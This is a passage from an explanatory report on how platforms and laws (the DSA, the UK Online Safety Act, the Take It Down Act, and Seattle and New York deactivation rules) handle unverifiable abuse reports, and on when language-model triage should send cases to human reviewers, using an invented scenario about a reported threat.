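| Digital Services Act, Articles 16 and 23 | Reasons, exact location, name and email address, statement of good faith | Illegality must be clear without a detailed legal examination | A warning, then a temporary stop to processing their notices |
| Online Safety Act, section 192 | No fixed list | Reasonable grounds to infer that the content is illegal | No penalty in section 192; the regulator's codes let services disregard manifestly unfounded complaints |
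| Take It Down Act | Signature, location, good-faith statement that there was no consent, contact details | No finding beyond a valid request | No penalty in the Act |
| Twitch (2021) | Evidence that investigators can verify | Preponderance of the evidence | Suspension for many frivolous reports, or for encouraging fake ones |
| Patreon (2017) | Conduct that anyone can observe | A recording shows it | None stated |
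| Seattle ordinance | Nothing; a customer just complains in the app | Preponderance of the evidence, after an investigation | None |

None of the three statutes would make a platform act on Maya's report. They cover material on the service, and Leo's call left none.

### Notices under EU law

Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires services that store users' material to let anyone report "specific items of information" as illegal. The reporting form must make it easy to submit "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated notices" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The reporter has to explain why the material is illegal but doesn't have to prove it. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave out their names.

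A well-explained notice can affect a host's liability. In the EU, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users store until it learns of it. A notice gives the host that knowledge if a diligent provider could identify the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination", a test that the EU's highest court had used in a 2021 judgment about YouTube. Merely calling a post illegal isn't enough, according to *Article 16*, an annotated copy of the provision. A host that ignores a notice that passes the test may lose its protection, according to the law firm Crowell's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*. Even then, the host would owe money only if a court found that it had broken some other law.

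This test helps with clear violations but does little to resolve disputed facts. Suppose Dan posts publicly that Leo threatened him, and Leo reports the post as defamation. Whether the post is illegal depends on whether the threat happened, which the platform can't determine from Leo's notice, however carefully it reviews it. The notice therefore probably doesn't give the platform knowledge of anything illegal, so the platform can leave the post up without losing its protection. If Leo attached a court judgment in his favour, the notice would give the platform that knowledge.

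According to Prighter, Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently files "manifestly unfounded" ones, and to assess each case individually. The factors include how many unfounded notices the person filed, what share of their notices those were, how much harm they did and, if the platform can tell, what the person intended. The Act's preamble explains that a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see that it is, without substantive analysis. Maya's report is far from meeting that definition. A platform that counted every unconfirmed report as unfounded would eventually stop processing notices from the people who most often report unrecorded abuse.

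The word "frequently" leaves a gap. If forty people who dislike Leo each file one false notice, none of them has done so frequently.

Platforms can also break EU law by making reporting too hard. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) describes preliminary European Commission findings that treat accessible reporting, free of manipulative design, as a core obligation. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. Requiring a screenshot with every report would keep out some false claims, but a platform might struggle to defend the requirement.

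### Reasonable grounds to infer

When a service judges whether content is illegal, section 192 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires it to use "all relevant information that is reasonably available" to it. If that information gives it "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content is illegal, it must treat the content as illegal. The grounds must cover every element of the offence, including the sender's state of mind, and the service must have no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

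The Act's own offence of sending threatening communications, for example, applies to a message that threatens death or serious harm if the sender meant the recipient to fear that someone would carry out the threat, or was reckless about it. If Leo writes to Dan, "Log back in and I'll break your legs," the words convey the threat, while last night's call and Dan's absence since then bear on what Leo intended. If the two had exchanged that line for years and always laughed afterwards, the inference of intent would be much weaker.

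"Reasonable grounds to infer" is a lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it may be lower than a preponderance of the evidence. The same information can give reasonable grounds for two incompatible conclusions. If a moderator thinks a message is 40% likely to be a real threat and 60% likely to be a joke, a literal reading of section 192 of the UK Online Safety Act might still require the platform to treat it as illegal. Graham Smith, a lawyer who has written about the Act since its early drafts, argues that the test will lead services to remove legal posts because they see only a fraction of the facts.

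The rule on defences adds to this effect. The service only has to check whether the information it holds suggests a defence, and doesn't have to rule one out. Defences usually depend on facts outside the service, such as why someone sent a message, so the service often holds no information that suggests one.

Section 193 requires Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to publish guidance on these judgements. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) gives its final position. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Draft Update Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* reports that Ofcom consulted on an update between 24 March and 24 April 2026. In its original consultation, Ofcom noted that services may remove more than the law requires if their terms make this clear. A British platform could therefore act on Maya's report under its own rules.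 The Act wouldn't require it to, and its content duties don't cover live voice calls between two people.

### A signature and 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act requires the least judgment from the platform. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists the four parts of such a request: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that there was no consent, and contact details. An authorised representative can file it for the person shown.

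The platform can see the image but can't tell whether the person in it agreed to its publication, just as it can't tell what Leo said on the call. The Act therefore has the platform rely on the signed statement. This is reasonable because an intimate image can spread beyond recall within hours, while someone who loses a lawful image can usually post it again later. A similar comparison of the harm from each kind of error supported muting Leo at a probability of 24%.

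The Act has few protections against false requests, however. Unlike American copyright law, it sets no penalty for lying on the form and gives the person who posted the image no procedure for disputing a removal. The Act also shields platforms from liability when they remove images in good faith, even if the images were lawfully published, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can punish platforms that miss the deadline. A platform that considers only its own interests therefore has reason to require almost no evidence before removing an image.

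The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the Act passed that people would use it against lawful speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, supported making such abuse a crime but objected to the removal procedure because it lacked safeguards against false reports. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Adult performers are an obvious target, since a former partner could get a performer's paid work removed by signing one false sentence.

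Evidence from the first months covers only one kind of error, platforms acting too slowly. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told people to complain to the agency if a platform had neither removed an image nor answered them after 48 hours. The deadline also applies to copies of the image, according to an FTC notice reprinted in Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent* (2026). These complaints will show how often platforms miss the deadline, but not how many lawful images they removed, which is the error the critics predicted.

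### Conduct away from the platform

A company that punishes users for what they do elsewhere has to establish facts that its own records don't contain. Twitch began punishing off-platform conduct in 2018 under a one-sentence policy. In the summer of 2020, many people in the games industry came forward with accounts of sexual harassment and assault, and Twitch indefinitely suspended several accused streamers without public explanation.

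Marinett (2021), in *The new frontier of platform policy*, gives three reasons why such cases are harder than ordinary moderation. First, the platform has no special access to the facts, so it depends on evidence from other people, which it has little experience in obtaining, verifying and weighing. Second, the investigation deals with very sensitive events, so a leak can endanger the person who reported them. Third, the penalty is usually an indefinite suspension, which can take away someone's income and which the public may read as confirmation that the accusation was true. Marinett concludes that platforms need a much clearer process for these cases, not that they should stay out of them.

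Twitch rewrote its policy on off-service misconduct in April 2021. For conduct entirely outside Twitch, *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021) covers only a list of grave offences, such as sexual assault, child grooming, terrorist recruiting and credible threats of mass violence. Twitch said it would act only on a preponderance of the evidence, after its law enforcement response team or an outside law firm had verified that evidence. The evidence could include links, screenshots, video, interviews and police filings. Twitch also said it would not act against the account until the investigation ended.

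Using a preponderance standard for an indefinite ban means treating a wrongful ban as no worse than a missed offender. That is defensible for sexual assault but much harder to defend for an insult, which may be one reason to keep the list short. If Leo had threatened Dan on an outside app, Twitch would not have investigated, because a threat to one friend isn't on the list. If Leo had also harassed Dan on Twitch, the company would have considered the outside threat as part of that case, provided someone could verify it.

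The 2021 policy also allowed Twitch to suspend people who encourage others to submit fake reports. This would cover someone who organises forty people to file one complaint each, which Article 23 does not. Marinett points out that the policy did not explain how Twitch would evaluate evidence, what part either side would play in the decision, or whether anyone could appeal if new evidence came up. A Twitch executive told a reporter that people under investigation could respond, but the policy did not include this.

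In 2017, Patreon removed the Canadian activist Lauren Southern, who had joined a campaign to obstruct boats that rescue migrants in the Mediterranean. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, said afterward that the company judged "manifest observable behavior", meaning what a camera or microphone had recorded, and ignored motives and beliefs.

Such a rule lets the company avoid most disputes about what happened, but it excludes Dan's first-hand account as well as Maya's second-hand one. It also doesn't settle disputes about meaning. In December 2018 Patreon closed the account of Carl Benjamin, a British YouTuber, over slurs in an interview on another person's channel. Although everyone could hear the recording, people still argued about whether the words were hate speech and whether Patreon's rules applied to another site. Recordings are also weaker evidence now than they were in 2017, because anyone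 can generate a convincing fake voice.

### Customer complaints against app workers

Drivers and couriers who work through apps often lose their accounts because of a customer's report, which the industry calls deactivation. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, argues that companies frequently deactivate delivery workers over customer complaints they never verified, though it gives no figure for how often.

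Seattle's ordinance on deactivating app-based workers, in force since January 2025, sets the most detailed standard. Before most deactivations, the company must investigate fairly and objectively and show by a preponderance of the evidence that the worker broke its policy. The deactivation must be reasonably proportionate to the offence, and the company must give the worker the records behind its decision (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*).

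Requiring an investigation as well as a standard of proof prevents a company from upholding complaints based only on how often such complaints are true. If a company believed that 60% of complaints about drivers were true, every complaint would meet the preponderance standard before anyone looked into it. Cohen's case against everyone at the rodeo has the same flaw.

Hearing from the driver often changes little, though. Suppose a complaint leaves the probability of guilt at 50%, as Dan's own report did, and that all innocent drivers and nine in ten guilty ones deny the accusation. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers the probability only to 47%. An investigation is useful when it finds evidence that doesn't depend on the driver's word, such as a trip route, dashcam footage or another passenger's account.

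Requiring proof of each incident separately can also hide a pattern. If three unconnected passengers complain about the same driver, and each complaint has a 40% chance of being true, none of them meets the standard. But the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The legal scholars Alon Harel and Ariel Porat argued in 2009 that courts should sometimes combine probabilities across separate charges like this. The calculation works only if the complaints are independent. It would therefore be unsafe for the forty reports about Leo, but it fits the Pennsylvania driver whom three Uber passengers reported within 15 days. A company bound by a standard like Seattle's could write its policy to cover repeated credible complaints, though a worker might well argue that these don't prove a violation.

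Seattle's standard has been tested little so far. Until 31 May 2027, the city can check only whether companies followed the required steps when deactivating a worker, not whether they had a permissible reason. Workers can already sue over the reason. On 4 March 2026, a divided federal appeals court rejected an attempt by Uber and Instacart to block the ordinance on free speech grounds, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*.

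New York City passed a stricter law for ride-hail drivers in January 2026. Companies would need just cause or a genuine economic reason to remove a driver, and they would bear the burden of proof, according to Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026). A company could still remove a driver immediately over an allegation alone of violence, sexual harassment or discrimination, according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), but it would need proof to keep the driver off.

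Wiessner (2026), in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*, reports that a federal judge, Gregory Woods, blocked the law on 21 July, a week before it was due to take effect. Woods found that the law probably impaired the companies' contracts without a broad enough public benefit to justify doing so. The companies had argued that it would keep drivers accused of sexual misconduct on the road. But the law let companies remove a driver immediately on an allegation, so that danger would arise mainly later, if a company couldn't prove a true complaint and had to reinstate the driver. Unions have asked an appeals court to revive the law, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

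A bill in the New York State Senate would require a company to give back pay to a ride-hail driver it removed over an allegation of egregious misconduct that it can't substantiate. Back pay would start only from the fifteenth day, so the driver would bear the loss for the first two weeks. Another State Senate bill, on delivery workers, would use Seattle's preponderance-of-the-evidence test and let a company finish its investigation if the worker refuses to take part.

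The dispute has since moved to couriers. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October to stop a New York City law on deactivating delivery workers, due to take effect in January 2027. Instacart argues that even limited detail about a complaint could let a worker identify the customer who made it. The worry is reasonable, since a courier may have made only a few deliveries that day. But a worker who doesn't know which delivery the complaint concerns can't offer evidence to refute it, so withholding the details also makes the company's finding less reliable.

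Instacart deactivated about 5% of its New York workers in the past year, or roughly 600 people, and Amazon deactivated 2.9%, or about 2,100. In Chicago, companies reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 ride-hail drivers they had removed (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*). The low reinstatement rate alone doesn't show whether the companies were nearly always right or their appeals rarely work.

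### What a language model could apply as written

A language model could apply the Take It Down rule today, but most of the work doesn't need one, since ordinary software can check for a signature and contact details and image-matching tools can find copies. A model might help a frightened person fill in a missing part of the form. Models are poor at telling lies from truth in text, but that does no harm here because the rule doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the reporter.

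A model is nearly as well suited to applying Article 16. It can check whether a notice gives reasons, and an intake assistant can ask for them if there are none. The evidence record also helps with the test of clear illegality, because the model can note which fact would make the post illegal and whether the platform can check it. In Leo's defamation notice, that fact is what he said on an unrecorded call, so the notice fails the test however persuasive it is. The platform must tell the reporter if it used automated means to process the notice or decide on it.

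Software can keep the Article 23 count, but the platform has to control what goes into it. If a model's rejections counted as unfounded notices, its errors would accumulate against the groups of reporters it rejects more often, and those reporters would then lose the ability to report. Only notices that the platform has shown to be baseless should count.

Under section 192, what information counts as reasonably available depends partly on whether people, automated systems or both make the judgement. This could weaken the duty, because a company might argue that a model shown only one message had nothing else available. That argument would be unconvincing from a large company that stores the rest of the conversation. A platform can avoid the problem by giving the model the surrounding messages and the logs, and by having it answer separately on each element of the offence and on any defence,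 with "not shown" as an option.

The Twitch and Seattle standards assume investigative work that a model cannot do just by reading a report. On the invented figures, Maya's report reaches 24% and Dan's own reaches 50%, just short of more likely than not. Exceeding 50% takes new evidence. A model could write to Dan and Leo and file their answers, which would improve on current practice in many cases. But it can't get a police report that the police won't release, or notice that a witness keeps looking at someone else in the room before answering.

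A bigger risk is that a company uses the model's estimate in place of an investigation. A model asked for the probability that a driver harassed a passenger will usually give one, even if it has only the complaint to go on. An estimate of 72% would look like a preponderance of the evidence because it is above 50%, though much of it may come from how the passenger wrote the complaint. Seattle's ordinance forbids a company from deactivating the driver on that basis without an investigation.

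## When and how a case should go to a person

Under a rule like Seattle's, somebody has to investigate. No large platform has enough staff to investigate every report, so a triage system needs a way to choose which cases people see. Those people also have to judge the cases for themselves, because a reviewer who approves whatever the model proposes only delays the result.

### Three ways to choose the cases

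A platform can choose cases by severity and send human reviewers every report that alleges grave harm or would lead to a heavy penalty. Meta's promise to keep people on appeals against disabled accounts is an example. The rule is easy to check because it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. But reporters control what they allege, and some will write "threat" once they learn that the word brings a human reviewer. The proposed penalty is harder to manipulate, since the platform picks it. But if only penalties trigger review, nobody will see the serious reports that the model wrongly closes, so the platform also needs to send reviewers some of the reports the model closes.

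Sending people the cases where the model is most uncertain has them review the cases it is most likely to get wrong, but the uncertainty that matters is about which action to take. If the model estimates a 24% chance that Leo threatened Dan, the facts are in serious doubt, but the platform clearly shouldn't ban Leo, because a ban requires 91%. A mute requires only 20%, so a slightly lower estimate would reverse that decision. The platform should therefore measure how far the estimate is from the nearest action threshold and ignore how far it is from 50%.

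A platform can also choose cases for human review by type of evidence, for example by sending a person any penalty that rests only on unverified testimony. Software can apply this rule by looking in the evidence record for a confirmed check beside the claim that justifies the penalty. The rule doesn't use a probability, so persuasive writing can't change the result. But a reviewer who reads only Maya's text has no more information than the model had, and people tell lies from truth little better than chance. The rule is useful if the reviewer can write to Dan, search for related messages or refuse the penalty.

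Most of these gaps would be covered if fixed rules sent cases involving heavy penalties or unverified testimony to a person, and the system's uncertainty determined which other cases to send. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that language models are more useful for separating hard cases from easy ones than for deciding the hard ones more accurately. People often disagree about the right answer in hard cases, so Huang thinks a platform earns acceptance there by giving good reasons and letting users take part.

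### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system decides a case only if its estimated chance of being right is high enough, and passes the rest to a person. Call that chance *s*, the cost of a wrong decision C_err and the cost of a review C_rev. If reviewers never made mistakes, the system should escalate when

(1 − *s*) × C_err > C_rev

If a wrong decision is 20 times as costly as a review, the system should escalate whenever *s* is below 95%.

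In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to estimate *s* from moderation decisions with known answers. Its inputs included the probability the LLM gave each label and the LLM's stated confidence. They tested it on about 900 decisions about English texts, 150 of them wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the LLM, the second model sent 148 decisions to people, while the best simple rule, based on the gap between the LLM's two likeliest labels, sent 331.

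The published scores imply that the second model would have sent reviewers 105 of the 150 mistakes, and the simple rule 117. The second model saved more than half of the reviews but let 12 more mistakes through. Bachar and colleagues report that costs fell from $132 to $38, but this overstates the gain because their formula drops the cost of each mistake a reviewer catches and then subtracts it again. If each mistake is counted once, the second model costs roughly $120, close to the $127 for trusting the LLM every time.

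The saving is small because a mistake in this experiment costs only about one and a half times as much as a review. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers a company would lose. A platform that counted the harm to a wrongly banned user would have far more to gain from choosing cases well. In their results on short videos in 12 languages, escalations of GPT-4o's decisions fell from 73 to 38, but for three open models the second model cost no less than the simple rule.

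The LLM in these tests could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy was. A report that lacks evidence should go to someone who can contact witnesses, and a case that the rules don't cover should go to whoever writes the rules.

### Learning to defer when reviewers are short of time

Selective prediction considers only how often the model is wrong. Learning to defer also considers how often the reviewer would be. The system learns both rates from past cases and chooses which ones to hand over so as to minimise the sum of

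- the model's chance of error × C_err, for each case the model decides
- the reviewer's chance of error × C_err, plus C_rev, for each case a person decides

Suppose one reviewer has an hour, 18 reports are waiting (six of each kind in the table), and all mistakes are equally bad. The rates are invented.

| Kind of report | Model wrong | Reviewer wrong | Minutes per case | Mistakes prevented per case |
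|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded call, nobody to ask | 45% | 45% | 10 | 0 |
| Unrecorded call, a named witness to ask | 40% | 15% | 10 | 0.25 |
| Message full of private jokes | 30% | 10% | 5 | 0.20 |

If the platform sends the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, the reviewer spends the whole hour on calls with nobody to ask and prevents no mistakes. If it sends the cases where a person helps most, the reviewer handles the six with witnesses and prevents 1.5 mistakes on average. If it also accounts for how long each case takes, the reviewer can finish all six joke messages in half an hour and then take three witness cases, which prevents 1.95 mistakes on average.

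The decision to hand over a case should also take the queue into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the penalty for handing over a case includes the extra waiting it causes for later ones, so the cutoff moves with the backlog. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for handing over a case when the queue is empty, the system escalates whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the handover penalty to 4, the system escalates only below 60%.

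This method fits abuse reports only in part. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right and that delay does equal harm in every case, and they tested the method on maths problems and medical exam questions. A day's delay does much more harm to someone facing a threat than to someone complaining about spam. A moving cutoff would also mean that Leo gets a human reviewer on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Saturday. The fixed rules on heavy penalties and unverified testimony should stay the same when the queue grows. If no reviewer is free, the platform can postpone the ban.

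### Calibration on past decisions

An LLM's stated confidence is a poor basis by itself for sending a case to a person. Models asked for a probability often answer near 0 or 100, and Bachar and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made their LLMs more confident and their confidence less accurate. Stated confidence still has some value alongside other signals, since costs rose by roughly 5% to 15% when the researchers removed it from the second model's inputs.

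Some models' confidence scores are more useful than others' for deciding which cases should go to a person. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of prose. The tests used five collections of moderation decisions, including cases under Reddit communities' rules and Facebook's hate speech policy. In several tests, Jev's confidence was good enough to let it decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people, although its probabilities were not consistently calibrated. Laya's confidence was much less useful for finding its mistakes.

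A platform can use its past decisions to correct the confidence an LLM states. Suppose an LLM stated a confidence of at least 95% in 2,000 past decisions, and reviewers who looked at those cases afresh agreed with 1,560 of the decisions. The software can then treat a stated confidence of 95% or more as 78%, and a platform with a cutoff of 95% would send all such cases to people. The platform needs separate counts for each kind of report and each language, and new counts whenever the model changes.

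Calibration works less well for unrecorded events because nobody knows the right answer in most past cases, so the platform can compare the model only with reviewers' opinions. The calibrated confidence score then estimates how often a reviewer would agree with the model. If the model and the reviewers tend to distrust the same people, the score will be high even where both are wrong.

The history is also incomplete, because reviewers normally see only the cases that the system escalates. If the system becomes overconfident about one kind of report, it stops escalating that kind and gets no reviews that could correct it. Saketos and colleagues address this by having their system assume the lowest accuracy that the completed reviews make plausible, so it keeps escalating until it has enough evidence. A simpler safeguard is to give reviewers a random sample of confident decisions, including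 reports that the system closed.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Human review can catch a model's errors only if reviewers disagree with the model when it is wrong. In a December 2025 experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues showed 373 people short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half of them lies. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth). The researchers generated the verdicts themselves. They told some participants that the detector was right 89% of the time and others 54%, and the verdicts matched those rates.

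When the detector called an account a lie, participants rated it on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the detector did. When it called an account truthful, they moved only 5 points towards "lie". The more confident the accusation was, the further participants moved from it. Some of that is an effect of the scale, since someone who starts from an extreme verdict has little room to move except towards the middle. But the scale can't explain all of it, because disagreement did not grow with confidence when the verdict was "truthful".

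This scepticism made the results worse when the detector was accurate. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the accurate detector scored 0.90 and the people using it scored 0.76. The inaccurate detector scored 0.54 and the people using it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone falsely.

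For reports like Maya's, that reluctance may be healthy. Real models are barely better than guessing at spotting lies in text, so a reviewer loses very little accuracy by resisting a model's confident verdict that she is lying. The result is more worrying where the model is better than a person, as it may be at recognising a network of fake accounts. The participants were also members of the public who were paid £1.80 and whose answers had no consequences for anyone.

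The opposite fault is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers, or experts on tasks outside their usual work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work.

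Moderators know their job, which should help, but many work through long queues, and *Power Echoes* (2026) notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. A platform can test whether its reviewers catch the model's errors by mixing in old cases where the model was wrong and the right answer is now known. If reviewers approve the model's decision in most of those cases, the review step isn't working.

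### The Allegheny hotline

A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a well-studied example of people working alongside a risk score. Since August 2016, software has used county records to score most reports of suspected neglect from 1 to 20. Call workers decide whether to investigate. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and call workers need a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

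A technical fault temporarily gave the software wrong data, so workers saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. Workers investigated 66% of the reports the software marked for default investigation, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

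The workers corrected some errors, but more than half of the mistaken default markings still led to an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught errors partly because they still had the original call and the full records, and had learned the job before the score existed. As staff leave, fewer workers will have that earlier experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior ones did.

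Race was the other concern, since more than half of the county's reports involve a Black child. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the software would have made alone, and found a smaller gap between Black and white children in the workers' decisions. GroupLens' 2022 summary of the study describes a worker who disregarded a parent's prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present report.

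The more recent *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the hotline's decisions before and after the software arrived, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the software, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The software narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. It also nearly halved the gap in removals from home within three months, reducing it by about 1.7 points. Two of the three researchers helped build the software, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

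Rittenhouse and colleagues call the 2022 comparison theoretical because nobody designed the software to run without people. The two findings are still compatible, because workers with the score had a smaller racial gap than workers without it, and a smaller gap than the score alone would have produced. The county still uses the tool.

People elsewhere in child welfare may pay less attention to such numbers. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones, but rarely changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the software put too much weight on the past and didn't account for context. If moderators behave the same way, showing them "24%" for Maya's report would change little, while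 showing them a badly calibrated "97%" might change a lot.

### When the review has no effect

Human review helps only if the reviewer's decision is applied to the account. Discord, a chat platform, compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and its staff review the matches because innocent images can look similar. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), the system was supposed to pause a user's uploads until someone had reviewed the match. A bug made it ban the account instead, and also stopped the ban from lifting automatically after the review.

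A bug in Discord's safety systems wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 onwards and another 200 in one weekend. Washenko (2026) reported it on 7 July in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*. One user claimed that pictures of square grids, including chessboards and Minecraft inventories, triggered the bans. Discord announced that it had restored all the accounts, but other users disputed this in a note attached to its post on X.

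The bans started with image matching rather than with a language model or users' reports, but the same fault could occur in any triage system, because the queue, review tool and account database are usually separate pieces of software. Discord could have noticed it by comparing the number of cases reviewers cleared each day with the number of accounts the system reopened. A platform can also run test accounts through the whole process every day and raise an alarm if one is still locked after a reviewer clears it.

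### What the reviewer should see

The reviewer should read Maya's own words before any summary by the model, which may leave out "Dan told me". The evidence record comes next, with the source of each claim, the call log and the checks nobody has made yet. For Maya's report, the most important entry is that nobody has asked Dan.

The model's recommendation should stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded an initial judgment. This takes a little time, but it gives the platform an independent judgment to compare with the model's and use for calibration. When the reviewer sees the recommendation, it should come with the best argument against it, because people in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues resisted wrong advice better when they saw arguments for several answers.

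Agreeing with the system's recommendation should also take as much effort as disagreeing with it. If approving a ban takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation, reviewers have an incentive to approve. Reviewers also need enough time to write to a witness, and a target based on cases closed per hour would discourage them from doing so.

### While a case waits

A platform can protect people before a reviewer is free, as long as the measure is easy to undo, as the temporary mute between Leo and Dan is. Because the mute has an end date, it won't restrict Leo indefinitely if the case is forgotten, but if the queue is long, Dan could lose protection before anyone reviews the case. The software should therefore move the case to the front of the queue before the mute expires, so that a person decides whether to renew it.

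If a report describes a weapon, an address, a time or a plan for suicide, the software should immediately alert a person on duty, however the model rates the reporter's credibility. At this stage the model should look for such details, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, while missing a real threat might lead to a death. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. American law lets a provider voluntarily disclose messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

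Outside such emergencies, referral to the police should be a separate decision, with its own reviewer and reasons, because a platform can't undo a police visit the way it can lift a mute. If reports went to the police automatically, even the weakest evidence could lead to the most serious consequence, and swatters could use the system to send police to their targets. Walter (2026), in *Moms of Black Newborns Often Flagged to Police Over Drug Use Claims*, reports that child welfare authorities in the United States referred Black families to the police 14,000 times over allegations they had not confirmed. Many of these cases began with unreliable hospital drug tests.

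### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Significant effects probably include the closure of someone's business because of a ban, but not a three-day mute between two users. Exceptions include automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that the person has explicitly consented to, but even then the company must let the person obtain human intervention.

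Human review must be more than nominal to satisfy the rule. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's removal of several drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a triage score that reviewers nearly always follow.

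In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions under contracts easier to justify. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, including human intervention.

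People who work through apps have stronger protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Companies must also have enough trained staff with the authority to overrule the software. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Because a directive generally binds private companies only through such laws, a worker's protection still depends on what their country has passed.

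The directive doesn't cover Leo, who is an ordinary user, and Article 22 would matter to him mainly if the platform moved towards a ban. The Digital Services Act requires human involvement mainly in appeals.

### Routing Maya's report

The rules in this section would take Maya's report through the following steps.

| Step | Who acts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build the record and check the call log | Model and software | The log confirms the call, and Maya's wording can't affect the result |
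| Ask Maya what Leo said, in his words | Model | "I'm outside your house" would send the case to the person on duty |
| Mute contact between Leo and Dan for three days | Software | 24% is above the 20% threshold, and a mistake is small and temporary |
| Send the case to a reviewer | Software | The threat rests only on second-hand testimony, the mute was a close call, and there is a witness to ask |
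| Read Maya's words and the record, and note a first view | Reviewer | The model's summary and recommendation could colour that view |
| Write to Dan without naming Maya | Reviewer | His answer is worth more than another reading of the report |
| Decide on the mute before it expires | Reviewer | Neither Leo nor Dan should depend on the length of the queue |

The reviewer doesn't refer the case to the police, because nothing in it suggests immediate danger and Dan can go to them himself. Dan may well guess who reported the call, so Maya should know before the message goes out that the platform will contact him.

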